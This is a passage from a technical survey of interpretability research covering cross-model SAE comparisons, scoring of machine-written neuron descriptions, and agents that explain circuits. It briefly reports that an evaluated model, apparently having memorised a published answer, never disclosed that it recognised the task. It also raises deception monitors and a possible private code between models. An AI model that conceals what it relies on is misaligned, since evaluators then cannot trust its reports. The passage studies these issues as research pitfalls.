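Other researchers have compared SAEs across models that differ in more than their seed. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Chen and co-workers (2025) learned a linear map with an added constant between the residual streams of models of different sizes. They used it to convert a small model's SAE into a starting point for training one on a larger model, which saved substantial computation. Kissane and co-workers (2024) found that SAEs trained on a base model usually work on the chat model derived from it, with only light further training.

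The second result is less surprising than the first, because a chat model starts with the base model's weights. It is still useful because developers make many versions of a model this way, and researchers may not have to start again for each one.

These comparisons need a baseline from within a single network, because SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds share only some of their entries. If two SAEs for network A share 40 per cent of their entries, and an SAE for network A shares 35 per cent with one for network B, then most of the disagreement comes from the SAEs. Without the 40 per cent figure, a researcher might attribute it to differences between the networks.

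### Two models that write code

Comparing larger models usually means comparing models that different companies trained on different data. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Programming languages suit this kind of study because their grammar already defines a list of concepts to look for. Wilam tested 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust.

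For each concept, he wrote prompts that used it and prompts that only contained its keyword. For example, one prompt might contain a real "for" loop and another the word "for" in a comment. He recorded which units in each layer were active on all the prompts that used the concept, then calculated the share of these that were not active on the keyword-only prompts. A high share suggests that the model has circuitry for the concept and not just for the word.

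Largely the same concepts had a high share in both models. The rank correlation between the models was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean the same order. In both models, Rust concepts had two to three times the share of Python concepts. But the concept-specific units were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, for both languages. The circuits also grew differently from layer to layer in the two models.

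Wilam concludes that different models represent the same things, but that where and how they process them varies. If he is right, someone who has found the circuit for loops in Qwen can expect DeepSeek to have one too, but will have to search for it separately.

The agreement could have a simpler explanation. Wilam notes that the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is. "For" appears in many comments and "import" in fewer, and this property of the text would affect any model. An untrained network would be a useful control, as it was for SAEs. The layer differences also depend on a fixed cut-off. Wilam counted a unit as active if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and used the same cut-off for every layer of both models. If one model has larger activations in its early layers, it would reach the cut-off sooner. Because Wilam recorded the outputs of MLP layers, the units may also be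 coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons.

He also tested whether the circuits affect behaviour, but only for Python in Qwen. If they do, switching off the units for a concept should do more harm on prompts that use the concept than on prompts that only contain the keyword, and more harm than switching off random units. The results clearly matched this prediction for four concepts, including "import" and "while", matched it marginally for two more, and did not match it for "break". So there is causal evidence for some circuits in one model, but not yet that the second model has circuits with the same effects.

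### Similar representations and different mechanisms

The broadest such claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and co-workers proposed in 2024. It holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. Researchers usually support it by comparing which inputs each network represents similarly. For example, two networks count as similar if both give "dog" and "wolf" similar activations and "bridge" a very different one, regardless of which neurons they use. Trott's finding that the curves of larger models were more alike fits the hypothesis, though it concerns the timing of one kind of head.

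Even if the hypothesis is true, similar representations do not imply similar mechanisms. The Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so their embeddings would look very similar, but comparing them couldn't show whether the next layer multiplies or takes absolute values. Chughtai and colleagues raised this problem for similarity measures in general, because networks are highly nonlinear and may arrive at similar features in different ways.

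Work from 2026 supports the distinction. McCann's bracket networks gave almost identical answers, and their activations matched closely after a rotation. He then aligned the weights of pairs of networks as well as he could and used one network to predict how much damage removing each of ten components would do to the other. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was only 0.52 to 0.69. Wilam's contrast between what models represent and how they process it also supports the distinction, although the doubts about his measurements apply here too.

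The kind of similarity that matters depends on what researchers want to do. If two models share representations, a monitor that detects a concept such as deception in the first model's activations could work on the second, once someone has found the right rotation or other map between them. But before applying a circuit-level explanation of how the first model comes to deceive to the second model, researchers would have to show separately that the second does so in the same way.

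### What researchers have varied so far

Researchers have tested changes of random seed most thoroughly, comparing hundreds of seeds for modular addition and nine for each of several Pythia models. They have also compared models of different sizes, although Trott's largest had only 410 million parameters. Changes of seed and size are the easiest to study because everything else can stay the same.

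There is much less evidence about architecture. The image generator that learned modular addition is a striking example, but its task was tiny. Qwen and DeepSeek are both transformers with gated MLPs, and they differ in training data, number of layers and starting point. As Wilam says, comparing two models can't show which of these differences is responsible for the different layers.

Hardly anyone has tested how circuits change when developers train a model to reason at length before it answers. SAEs trained on a base model usually still work on the chat model made from it, but reasoning training can be much longer and rewards different behaviour. A reasoning model may also spread one decision over thousands of tokens, while most circuits that researchers have compared explain a single token.

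Frontier models are the hardest case because their training runs are so expensive that developers have little reason to repeat one with another seed. Trott points out that even for smaller models, most developers don't release multiple seeds or intermediate versions, and that the available models are not a representative sample. Researchers can compare a frontier model with its successor, but the two usually differ in size, data and training method. If a circuit is missing from the successor, they can't tell which change removed it, or whether a second run of the original model would have had it.

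## Machine-written descriptions and how they are scored

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons. At five minutes each, describing them all would take one person about 13 years of full-time work, and the work might have to start again with the next model. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions. Nobody can check that many descriptions by hand either, so programs score them. If the scores are reliable, machines can do much of the judging that the sceptic reserves for people in the fourth premise.

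### The pipeline from 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The pipeline has four steps for each neuron:

1. A program runs a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and picks out the excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
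2. GPT-4 reads these excerpts as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation next to each, and writes a short description.
3. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, gets the description and some text without the activations. It predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the explanation score is

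score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Multiplying every prediction by ten would not change the score, so the simulator only has to predict the pattern of the activations, not their scale.

Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them. More capable models also wrote better descriptions, but even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people.

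Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in their lecture notes on the project, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores fell sharply as the model under study got larger. They also describe an attempt to find directions that are easier to explain than neurons. A program started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, and adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better. In one layer, directions found this way averaged 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the neurons. But this procedure moves the direction towards its description, so a high score shows that the direction is easy to describe, not that the network uses it.

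These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the models that write descriptions have improved so much. The scoring method has lasted longer, but it has a flaw that better models don't fix.

### A wrong description with a perfect score

Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also used top-and-random sampling, which scores a description on a mixture of excerpts, half with the neuron's strongest activations and half chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that an unfaithful description can easily get a perfect score on such a mixture.

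Suppose an invented neuron is run on 100,000 passages, and each passage is treated as having a single activation. The activation is 10 in the 100 passages that mention a violin or fiddle, and 4 in another 100 about people fiddling their accounts. The neuron is inactive in all the others, including 600 that mention other musical instruments.

GPT-4 receives only the strongest activations and describes the neuron as responding to "musical instruments". The test then uses five violin passages and five random ones. The description can only be wrong on a random passage that mentions another instrument or fiddled accounts. Such passages make up 0.7 per cent of the collection, so the chance that the five random passages include none of them is 0.993⁵, or about 97 per cent, and the description then gets a perfect score.

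A description's precision is the share of matching passages in which the neuron is active. Its recall is the share of passages with an active neuron that match the description. The description "musical instruments" matches 700 passages, but the neuron is active in only 100 of these, so precision is 14 per cent. The neuron is active in 200 passages altogether, so recall is 50 per cent.

| Description | Usual top-and-random score | Correlation over all passages | Precision | Recall |
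|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 1 | 0.35 | 14% | 50% |
| Violins and fiddles | 1 | 0.93 | 100% | 50% |
| Violins and fiddles, and more weakly fiddled accounts | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The usual test doesn't distinguish between these three descriptions. Correlation over all the passages shows that the first is flawed. The second misses half of the passages in which the neuron is active, but this barely lowers its score because the neuron's activation in those passages is weak.

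Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 0.6 per cent, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They measured precision and recall for 300 of these. They looked for false alarms by having GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit a description and put them into sentences, and for omissions by searching a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron that GPT-4 had linked to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

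So even the best descriptions from 2023 were often wrong, although they were far better than descriptions borrowed from other neurons, which had almost no predictive value. Among these 300 neurons, higher explanation scores weren't associated with better precision and recall. But all of them had scored between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still separate good descriptions from bad ones over a wider range.

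### Testing the tests

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examined 18 ways of scoring a description, using both vision and language models. Its two tests started from a description that was right or nearly right for a neuron, recorded as a list of the inputs that match it. One test deleted half of the matches at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other doubled the number of matches by adding random inputs, to imitate one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests.

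Only five of the 18 scores fell reliably in both tests. These included ordinary correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ordinary correlation fell for more than 99 per cent of neurons in both tests. With top-and-random sampling, it fell for only 60 per cent of neurons when the description became too broad. Recall alone never detected that a description was too broad. This is a problem for a very common human evaluation, in which people judge whether a description fits a neuron's strongest inputs, because it measures only recall.

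Most of the failures occurred because the neurons were rarely active. If a neuron is active on one input in 1,000, a description that matches that input and one other is wrong about only one input in 1,000, so many scores are barely lower than for a correct description. SAE entries are rarely active by design, so the choice of score matters even more for them.

A second experiment used neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, which each represent one class. Ordinary correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, while correlation with top-and-random sampling did much worse. Oikarinen and colleagues say that a good score must pass both of their tests, but that passing them is not enough to make a score good. Still, researchers can use the tests to check a scoring method without a person reading each description, which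 weakens the fourth premise.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Ordinary correlation scoring takes a lot of compute because the simulator must predict an entry's activity on every token in a lot of text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed scores for SAE entries that take less compute, by asking a language model yes-or-no questions instead of how active an entry will be.

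In detection, the model reads a description and several passages, then identifies which passages activate the entry. For an entry described as "the tight end position in American football", it should choose a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those are the words that activate the entry. A description that gets the words right but the context wrong tends to do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone.

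Scoring 100,000 entries with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million entries for GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Paulo and colleagues also drew their test passages from the whole range of an entry's activations, not just the strongest. This showed that descriptions written only from the strongest examples were concise but failed to account for weaker activations. Descriptions written from a wider range of examples covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too broad.

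With this change, a detection test can show that a description is incomplete, but it can still miss that the description is too broad. Suppose a test of the invented neuron uses 100 passages from across the neuron's range, half about violins and half about fiddled accounts, and 100 random passages in which it is inactive. "Musical instruments" scores about 75 per cent because it misses the fiddled accounts. "Violins and fiddles" scores the same, because hardly any random passage mentions a trumpet. To separate the two descriptions, the test would need passages that fit "musical instruments" but don't activate the neuron, such as passages about trumpets. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive passages needs more work. Huang and colleagues' method of generating examples from the description is one way to find suitable passages.

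### Comparing the scores with people's ratings

Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a full account of the active tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take even less compute reached only about 0.3.

This is moderate agreement, but it is not clear that higher agreement would be better. The people judged how well a description fitted particular texts, so they could easily miss that it also fits thousands of texts where the entry is inactive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) calls existing evaluations by paid online raters noisy and costly, and uses a model to choose the most informative inputs to show raters.

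People's approval can also be a poor guide to whether a description is useful. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used SAE entries to study how a language model's play changed as it trained on Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and conquest. Three experts judged whether the resulting hypotheses were clear and worth exploring. An automatic rating matched their judgement of clarity 85 per cent of the time for hypotheses based on single entries and 90 per cent of the time for those based on groups of related entries. For helpfulness, the figures were 75 and 95 per cent.

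Yan and colleagues then tested whether a hypothesis helped other language models tell early play from late play. Nine of 20 hypotheses from single entries helped, as did 26 of 29 from groups. The experts had also given high ratings to hypotheses that a language model wrote after reading summaries of the games, but only 3 of those 14 helped. A program that agreed perfectly with the experts would therefore have approved many hypotheses that didn't help.

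### Descriptions as causal claims

A description may predict exactly when a neuron is active even if the neuron has no effect on the model's answer. Bills and colleagues had a causal score for this reason. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-token predictions changed:

causal score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the change caused by using the simulated activations, and D(average) is the change caused by using the neuron's average activation everywhere. The score is 1 if the simulated values work as well as the real ones. This method took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute. Goodfire later used the same idea to test its neuron descriptions, which reversed most of the damage from ablation.

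Huang and colleagues used a stricter test. If a set of neurons represents years, copying their activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tested neurons whose descriptions mention numbers, verbs, times or places, which make up about 27 per cent of the neurons. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. It did work better for numbers, but the effect was modest.

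But neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had much stronger effects. In the first layer, the best fifth accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's effect. The experiment is therefore evidence against using GPT-4's descriptions to judge which neurons matter, but not against treating neurons as units. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, which fits the later finding that about 100 neurons control the choice of a verb form.

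Some units, like the neuron that adds "John", are easier to describe by what they do. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE entry that makes Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation, although no simple description covers the texts that activate it. To score such descriptions, they strengthen the entry while the model writes, and ask how much more likely a description seems to a language model that has read the result:

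score = average of [log p(description | changed text) − log p(description | normal text)]

A strong enough intervention makes a model repeat one word endlessly, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Real SAE entries scored higher than random ones, and entries scored higher with their own descriptions than with descriptions taken from other entries. Entries with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test.

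### Meanings that change with the text

The BERT neuron that seemed to change its meaning with the dataset comes from a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and co-workers, who called the effect an interpretability illusion. The neuron was the same in both cases, but its strongest examples came from different sets of sentences.

Suppose a neuron responds to text about both violins and fiddled accounts. In a collection of concert reviews, the passages that activate it most strongly would all be about violins, and a language model would describe it as detecting violins. In a collection of court reports, those passages would probably be about fiddled accounts, and the model would describe the same neuron as detecting financial fraud. Each description would pass a test on new passages from its own collection, so the test wouldn't reveal what the description misses. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring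 descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of text affects how often an SAE's entries are active. They ran 10 million tokens from a large web collection through a model with an SAE of 131,000 entries. About 30 per cent of the entries were active fewer than 200 times, and 15 per cent were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 15 and 1 per cent. But the average quality of the descriptions hardly depended on which of two general collections they used.

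A program can reduce the problem by describing each unit from several very different collections of text and flagging units whose descriptions disagree. This check can't cover kinds of text that nobody thought to include, which is the case that matters most to researchers looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

### Agreement between models

Outside a few special cases, such as the last layer of a classifier, nobody knows the right description of a unit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) worry in *DECODE* that because language models now both write and judge the descriptions, errors shared by the writer and the judge may go unnoticed. Their system treats agreement between models as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists do when several people code the same interview.

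Three language models from different companies described each of 16,384 SAE entries from Gemma 2 9B, and each description received three scores. A program broke the descriptions into phrases and grouped similar ones so that an expert could quickly see what the models agreed on. Three experts then sorted entries into five categories, one for well-explained entries and four for different kinds of failure, such as an entry with no coherent pattern or a description that missed the context. Each expert labelled about 100 entries fully by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest.

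Scoring each entry separately missed one failure, which resembles feature absorption. One entry was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own entry. Each description looked accurate by itself, and an expert noticed the arbitrary division only by comparing the two.

To measure accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 233 entries with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The results below are F1 scores averaged over the five categories:

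| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand-labelled entries only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Most of the rise to 0.62 came from replacing the classifier's labels with human ones, rather than from consulting several experts. Each of the 233 entries had a hand label from at least one of the three experts, so combining their labels left none of the classifier's in place. The experts' own labels were already about as good as the combined set.

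The study supports the fourth premise in one respect. Automatic scoring identified only 10 per cent of the entries with no coherent pattern and classed most of the other incoherent entries as well explained, while the experts identified 67 to 87 per cent. However, the automatic method was better than the experts at finding well-explained entries and arbitrary divisions. The method was a simple set of cut-offs, so a current language model given the same evidence might do much better. The reference labels are also one researcher's interpretation of the categories, not an independent standard.

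Models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistake. Their agreement can also influence the people checking it. One expert who read the models' shared phrases before looking at the examples later had to reverse three judgements. The two experts who looked at the examples first did not have this problem.

### Models that describe activations in words

All of these methods describe a unit by collecting examples of its activity. Another approach gives a language model the activations themselves. In an early version, researchers ask a model for the meaning of a placeholder word and insert an SAE entry's direction into the residual stream at that word. The model then continues the text as if the placeholder had that meaning. Paulo and colleagues mention this version as a possibly cheaper alternative.

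More recent systems are trained specifically to describe model internals. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models, one trained to put an activation vector into words and the other to rebuild the vector from those words. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, listed natural-language autoencoders among its new tools in 2026.

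These systems can describe what is happening in a model at one point in one text, which a list of neuron descriptions does only indirectly. But fluent answers are easy to trust too much. Suppose an oracle receives an activation from the end of a letter about a late delivery and answers that the model is representing an annoyed customer. The activation contains a lot of information about the letter, so the answer may be a guess based on the topic, which any reader of the letter could make.

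A fair test therefore needs a second language model that reads the letter but never sees the activation. If the oracle answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the second model gets 60 right, only the difference of 10 is evidence that the oracle learned something from the activation that was not in the text. The comparison is more informative when the questions are hard to answer from the text alone. Researchers can train a model to keep a secret word that appears nowhere in the text, and see whether the oracle can name it. They can also swap in an activation from another text, which should change the oracle's answer if it relies on the activation.

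For a natural-language autoencoder, the natural score is how much of the vector h the second model recovers:

share recovered = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the rebuilt vector and h̄ is the average activation. The same control applies, because a plain summary of the text might also allow a good reconstruction. The two models might also develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a reader would not get from them. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar concern about the 2023 pipeline. Bills and colleagues addressed it by checking that people preferred the high-scoring descriptions. Another check is to reword the description without changing its meaning. If the reconstruction becomes much worse, it depended on something other than the meaning.

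### What people still decide

Evaluators must choose the test texts, the threshold for counting a unit as active, and the standard for deciding whether a text matches a description. As with the Titanic neuron, the threshold can change the result. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which gives "violins and fiddles" a recall of 50 per cent for the invented neuron. Counting only activations above half of the maximum raises its recall to 100 per cent. Some of the omissions in GPT-4's descriptions may therefore have been weak activations with little effect on the model.

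Ordinary language is vague, which makes it harder to decide which texts match a description. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions from 2023 contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. The answer determines which texts count as errors, but a model wrote the description, so there may be no intended reading to check against.

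Language models can apply a given standard fairly well. When Huang and colleagues checked the test sentences that GPT-3.5 had produced and sorted, more than 95 per cent were valid, and most of the mistakes concerned spelling, which a simple program can check. They suggest writing descriptions in a programming language, so that a computer could decide every match without interpretation. This would suit a neuron that detects words beginning with "an", but a program to recognise an annoyed customer would probably need another neural network.

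## AI agents that investigate other networks

An interpretability agent chooses what evidence to collect, as well as writing or scoring descriptions. It could therefore take over more of the four stages of automation: running the analysis, describing the result, choosing what to study and judging the explanation.

### From searching to experimenting

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a program called ACDC. The program treats a model as a graph of connected parts. It replaces the signal on each connection in turn and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes. The connections that remain form the circuit.

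Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that ACDC and its faster successors, such as EAP-IG, locate the parts of a circuit but leave people to work out what the parts do. For the sentence about Mary and John, ACDC might return a list of attention heads, and a researcher would still have to discover that some of them copy names. People also choose the behaviour, the prompts and the threshold below which a change in the output is ignored, so ACDC automates only the search for the circuit's parts.

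MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024) is an agent that studies neurons in vision models. It generates and edits images, measures how strongly each one activates the neuron, and uses the results to refine its hypothesis and choose the next experiment. An agent like this could have generated flames and fox faces to test whether the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) explains that in earlier systems, people decided which experiments to run and the language model only interpreted the results.

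### How InterpAgent revises a hypothesis

By 2026, researchers had built similar agents for language models, including those that wrote the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's audit. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system called InterpAgent, which mostly studies SAE entries. Its loop has six steps:

1. Start from one or more hypotheses about an entry, such as a description based on its strongest examples.
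2. For each hypothesis, write 12 prompts that should activate the entry and 12 similar prompts that should not.
3. Run the prompts through the model and record the entry's activations.
4. Score each hypothesis on seven measures. These include detection and fuzzing, a language model's rating of coherence, and the size of the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts.
5. Rank the hypotheses by their average place on the seven measures.
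6. Look at where the best hypotheses did worst, and write new ones that might do better.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or earlier if the leading hypothesis stays the same and no new counterexamples appear. If hypotheses with different meanings are about equally well supported at the end, InterpAgent reports them all and flags the entry as polysemantic.

The first description of one entry was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All the revised versions added that the text was in informal French. InterpAgent flagged another entry because descriptions about computer code and about medical research did similarly well.

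Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the first description with the revisions from up to four rounds. A revision ranked first for 64 per cent of entries with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. If the loop produces four revisions and all five descriptions are equally good, a revision will rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The French example shows that revision can help a lot, but measuring how often it helps would require comparing the first description with a single final one, on prompts not used in the revision.

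The agent also bases its prompts on the hypothesis it is testing. For the invented neuron that responds to violins and to fiddled accounts, an agent testing "violins and fiddles" would write prompts about violins and similar prompts about, say, trumpets. The description would pass because none of the prompts would mention accounts. So the loop is good at finding descriptions that are too broad, but it can miss a second meaning unless another hypothesis happens to include it.

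InterpAgent also automates part of choosing what to study. A user can ask for features related to Spanish without knowing where to look. The system groups prompts by the activations they produce, tests which entries are more active in one group than in the others, and has a language model discard all but 0.2 to 4 per cent of the candidates. The remaining entries were more active on relevant prompts than on random ones for five language families, computer code, mathematics and harmful content. Comparison with random prompts is a weak test, as it was for descriptions, and a person still has to think of the topic.

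### Apparent parity with human experts

The obvious way to test an agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved. Haklay and colleagues used six published circuit analyses. Two covered the name-completion task, one in GPT-2 small and one in a Pythia model. The other four covered choosing a later year, completing acronyms, naming the colour of an object, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 attention heads, and one also had four MLP layers.

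The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's parts, and had to find out what each part did. Other people had already chosen the prompts and identified the parts. Claude could look at where a head attends, convert intermediate activations into predicted words, or copy a part's activation from one prompt into another. In each round it interpreted the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. It used an average of 14 tool calls per part. It then grouped parts that seemed to do the same job.

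A second model, GPT-5, compared each of the agent's descriptions with all the human descriptions for that circuit and picked the closest. The agent's description counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the experts' description of the same part. By this measure the agent was competitive with the experts, though usually not perfect. But a simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass, without letting it run more experiments.

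Haklay and colleagues think the agent's experiments were useful but gave it no measured advantage because the test compares only final answers. The agent did design sensible experiments. For instance, it replaced the people in the name-completion prompt with a company and its client to see whether a head depended on personal names. Answers can also be marked correct by luck, because GPT-5 must choose one of the human descriptions. The circuit for later years has only two groups of parts, so a random choice would be right half the time.

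Some of the human answers were doubtful. Experts had described one attention head in the Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

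A bigger problem is that Claude had apparently memorised the published solution for the name-completion circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and said what each group did. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. During the actual test, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and made mistakes, so a reader of its reports would have had little reason to suspect memorisation.

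Claude could also guess well when it showed no sign of remembering the published result. Without running any experiments, it proposed an algorithm for the boxes task that was close to the published one. There are a limited number of ways to track an object in a box, and someone familiar with the field can guess which of them researchers are likely to have reported.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results on the name-completion task:

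result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so it did use the experimental results. Below that, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but repeating it on an unpublished circuit would help.

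### Testing whether parts are interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should have little effect on the model's predictions. They separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and the weights that determine what it passes on, and measured how much each swap changed the predictions. They defined the distance between two heads as the average of the two effects.

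They used these distances to score a grouping of heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

silhouette score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a head is at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group, its score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The average scores were:

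| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Names, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but on average worse than the experts'. On three tasks its best run beat the experts, although picking the best of many runs favours the agent. A researcher could still run an agent repeatedly and use the score to pick the most coherent grouping.

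Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts' groups, except in the Pythia model, where the correlation was close to zero. That model has the doubtful previous-token head, so the experts' groups, the new score or both may be wrong.

The swap test moves a small part of the judging to a program. It checks how the agent groups heads, but not how it describes them. An agent could correctly group the heads that copy names but describe them all as copying verbs, and its score would not change. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

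### Circuits with a known answer

Khan and colleagues used networks built to contain a known circuit instead of using published circuits. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers. For each one, a person wrote a short program and a compiler turned it into weights. Further training then made the weights look more like those of an ordinary network without changing what each part does.

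One of these networks reads a sequence and computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "x a x x", the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. An agent given the network, the list of parts and a few examples should be able to find both roles, and researchers can check its answers against the original program.

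Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes one part at a time, forms a hypothesis, and then writes and runs code to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another. At the end it gives each part one of five labels, describes its role in words, and says what the whole network does. The results with four language models were:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
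|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label for a part | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description of a part (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest to get right. One of the five labels applies to 72 of the 163 parts, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44 per cent of the time. The descriptions are harder, and even the best model got little more than half of the available credit.

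Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the descriptions and the accounts of the task, and the lower of the two scores counted. To check these judges, two people scored a sample of 68 descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the people and the models was 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for accounts of the task, compared with 0.83 and 0.96 between the two people. So a language model can score an explanation nearly as consistently as a person when there is an answer key.

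Checking an explanation is much harder without an answer key, and HyVE had the most trouble with this. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but failed at the testing stage because their plans were incomplete, their code crashed or their results were inconclusive. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only about half of its code ran, while Claude's code was the most reliable. An agent that combined these strengths might do considerably better, and newer models tend to fix problems like crashing code. Incomplete plans are more worrying because they can produce clear results that support a wrong explanation.

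Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Claude explained 8 of the circuit's 10 parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. This is encouraging, since nobody planted the circuit. But the answer key was again an earlier human analysis, so the same doubts about memory and incomplete answers apply.

### Reading and editing raw weights

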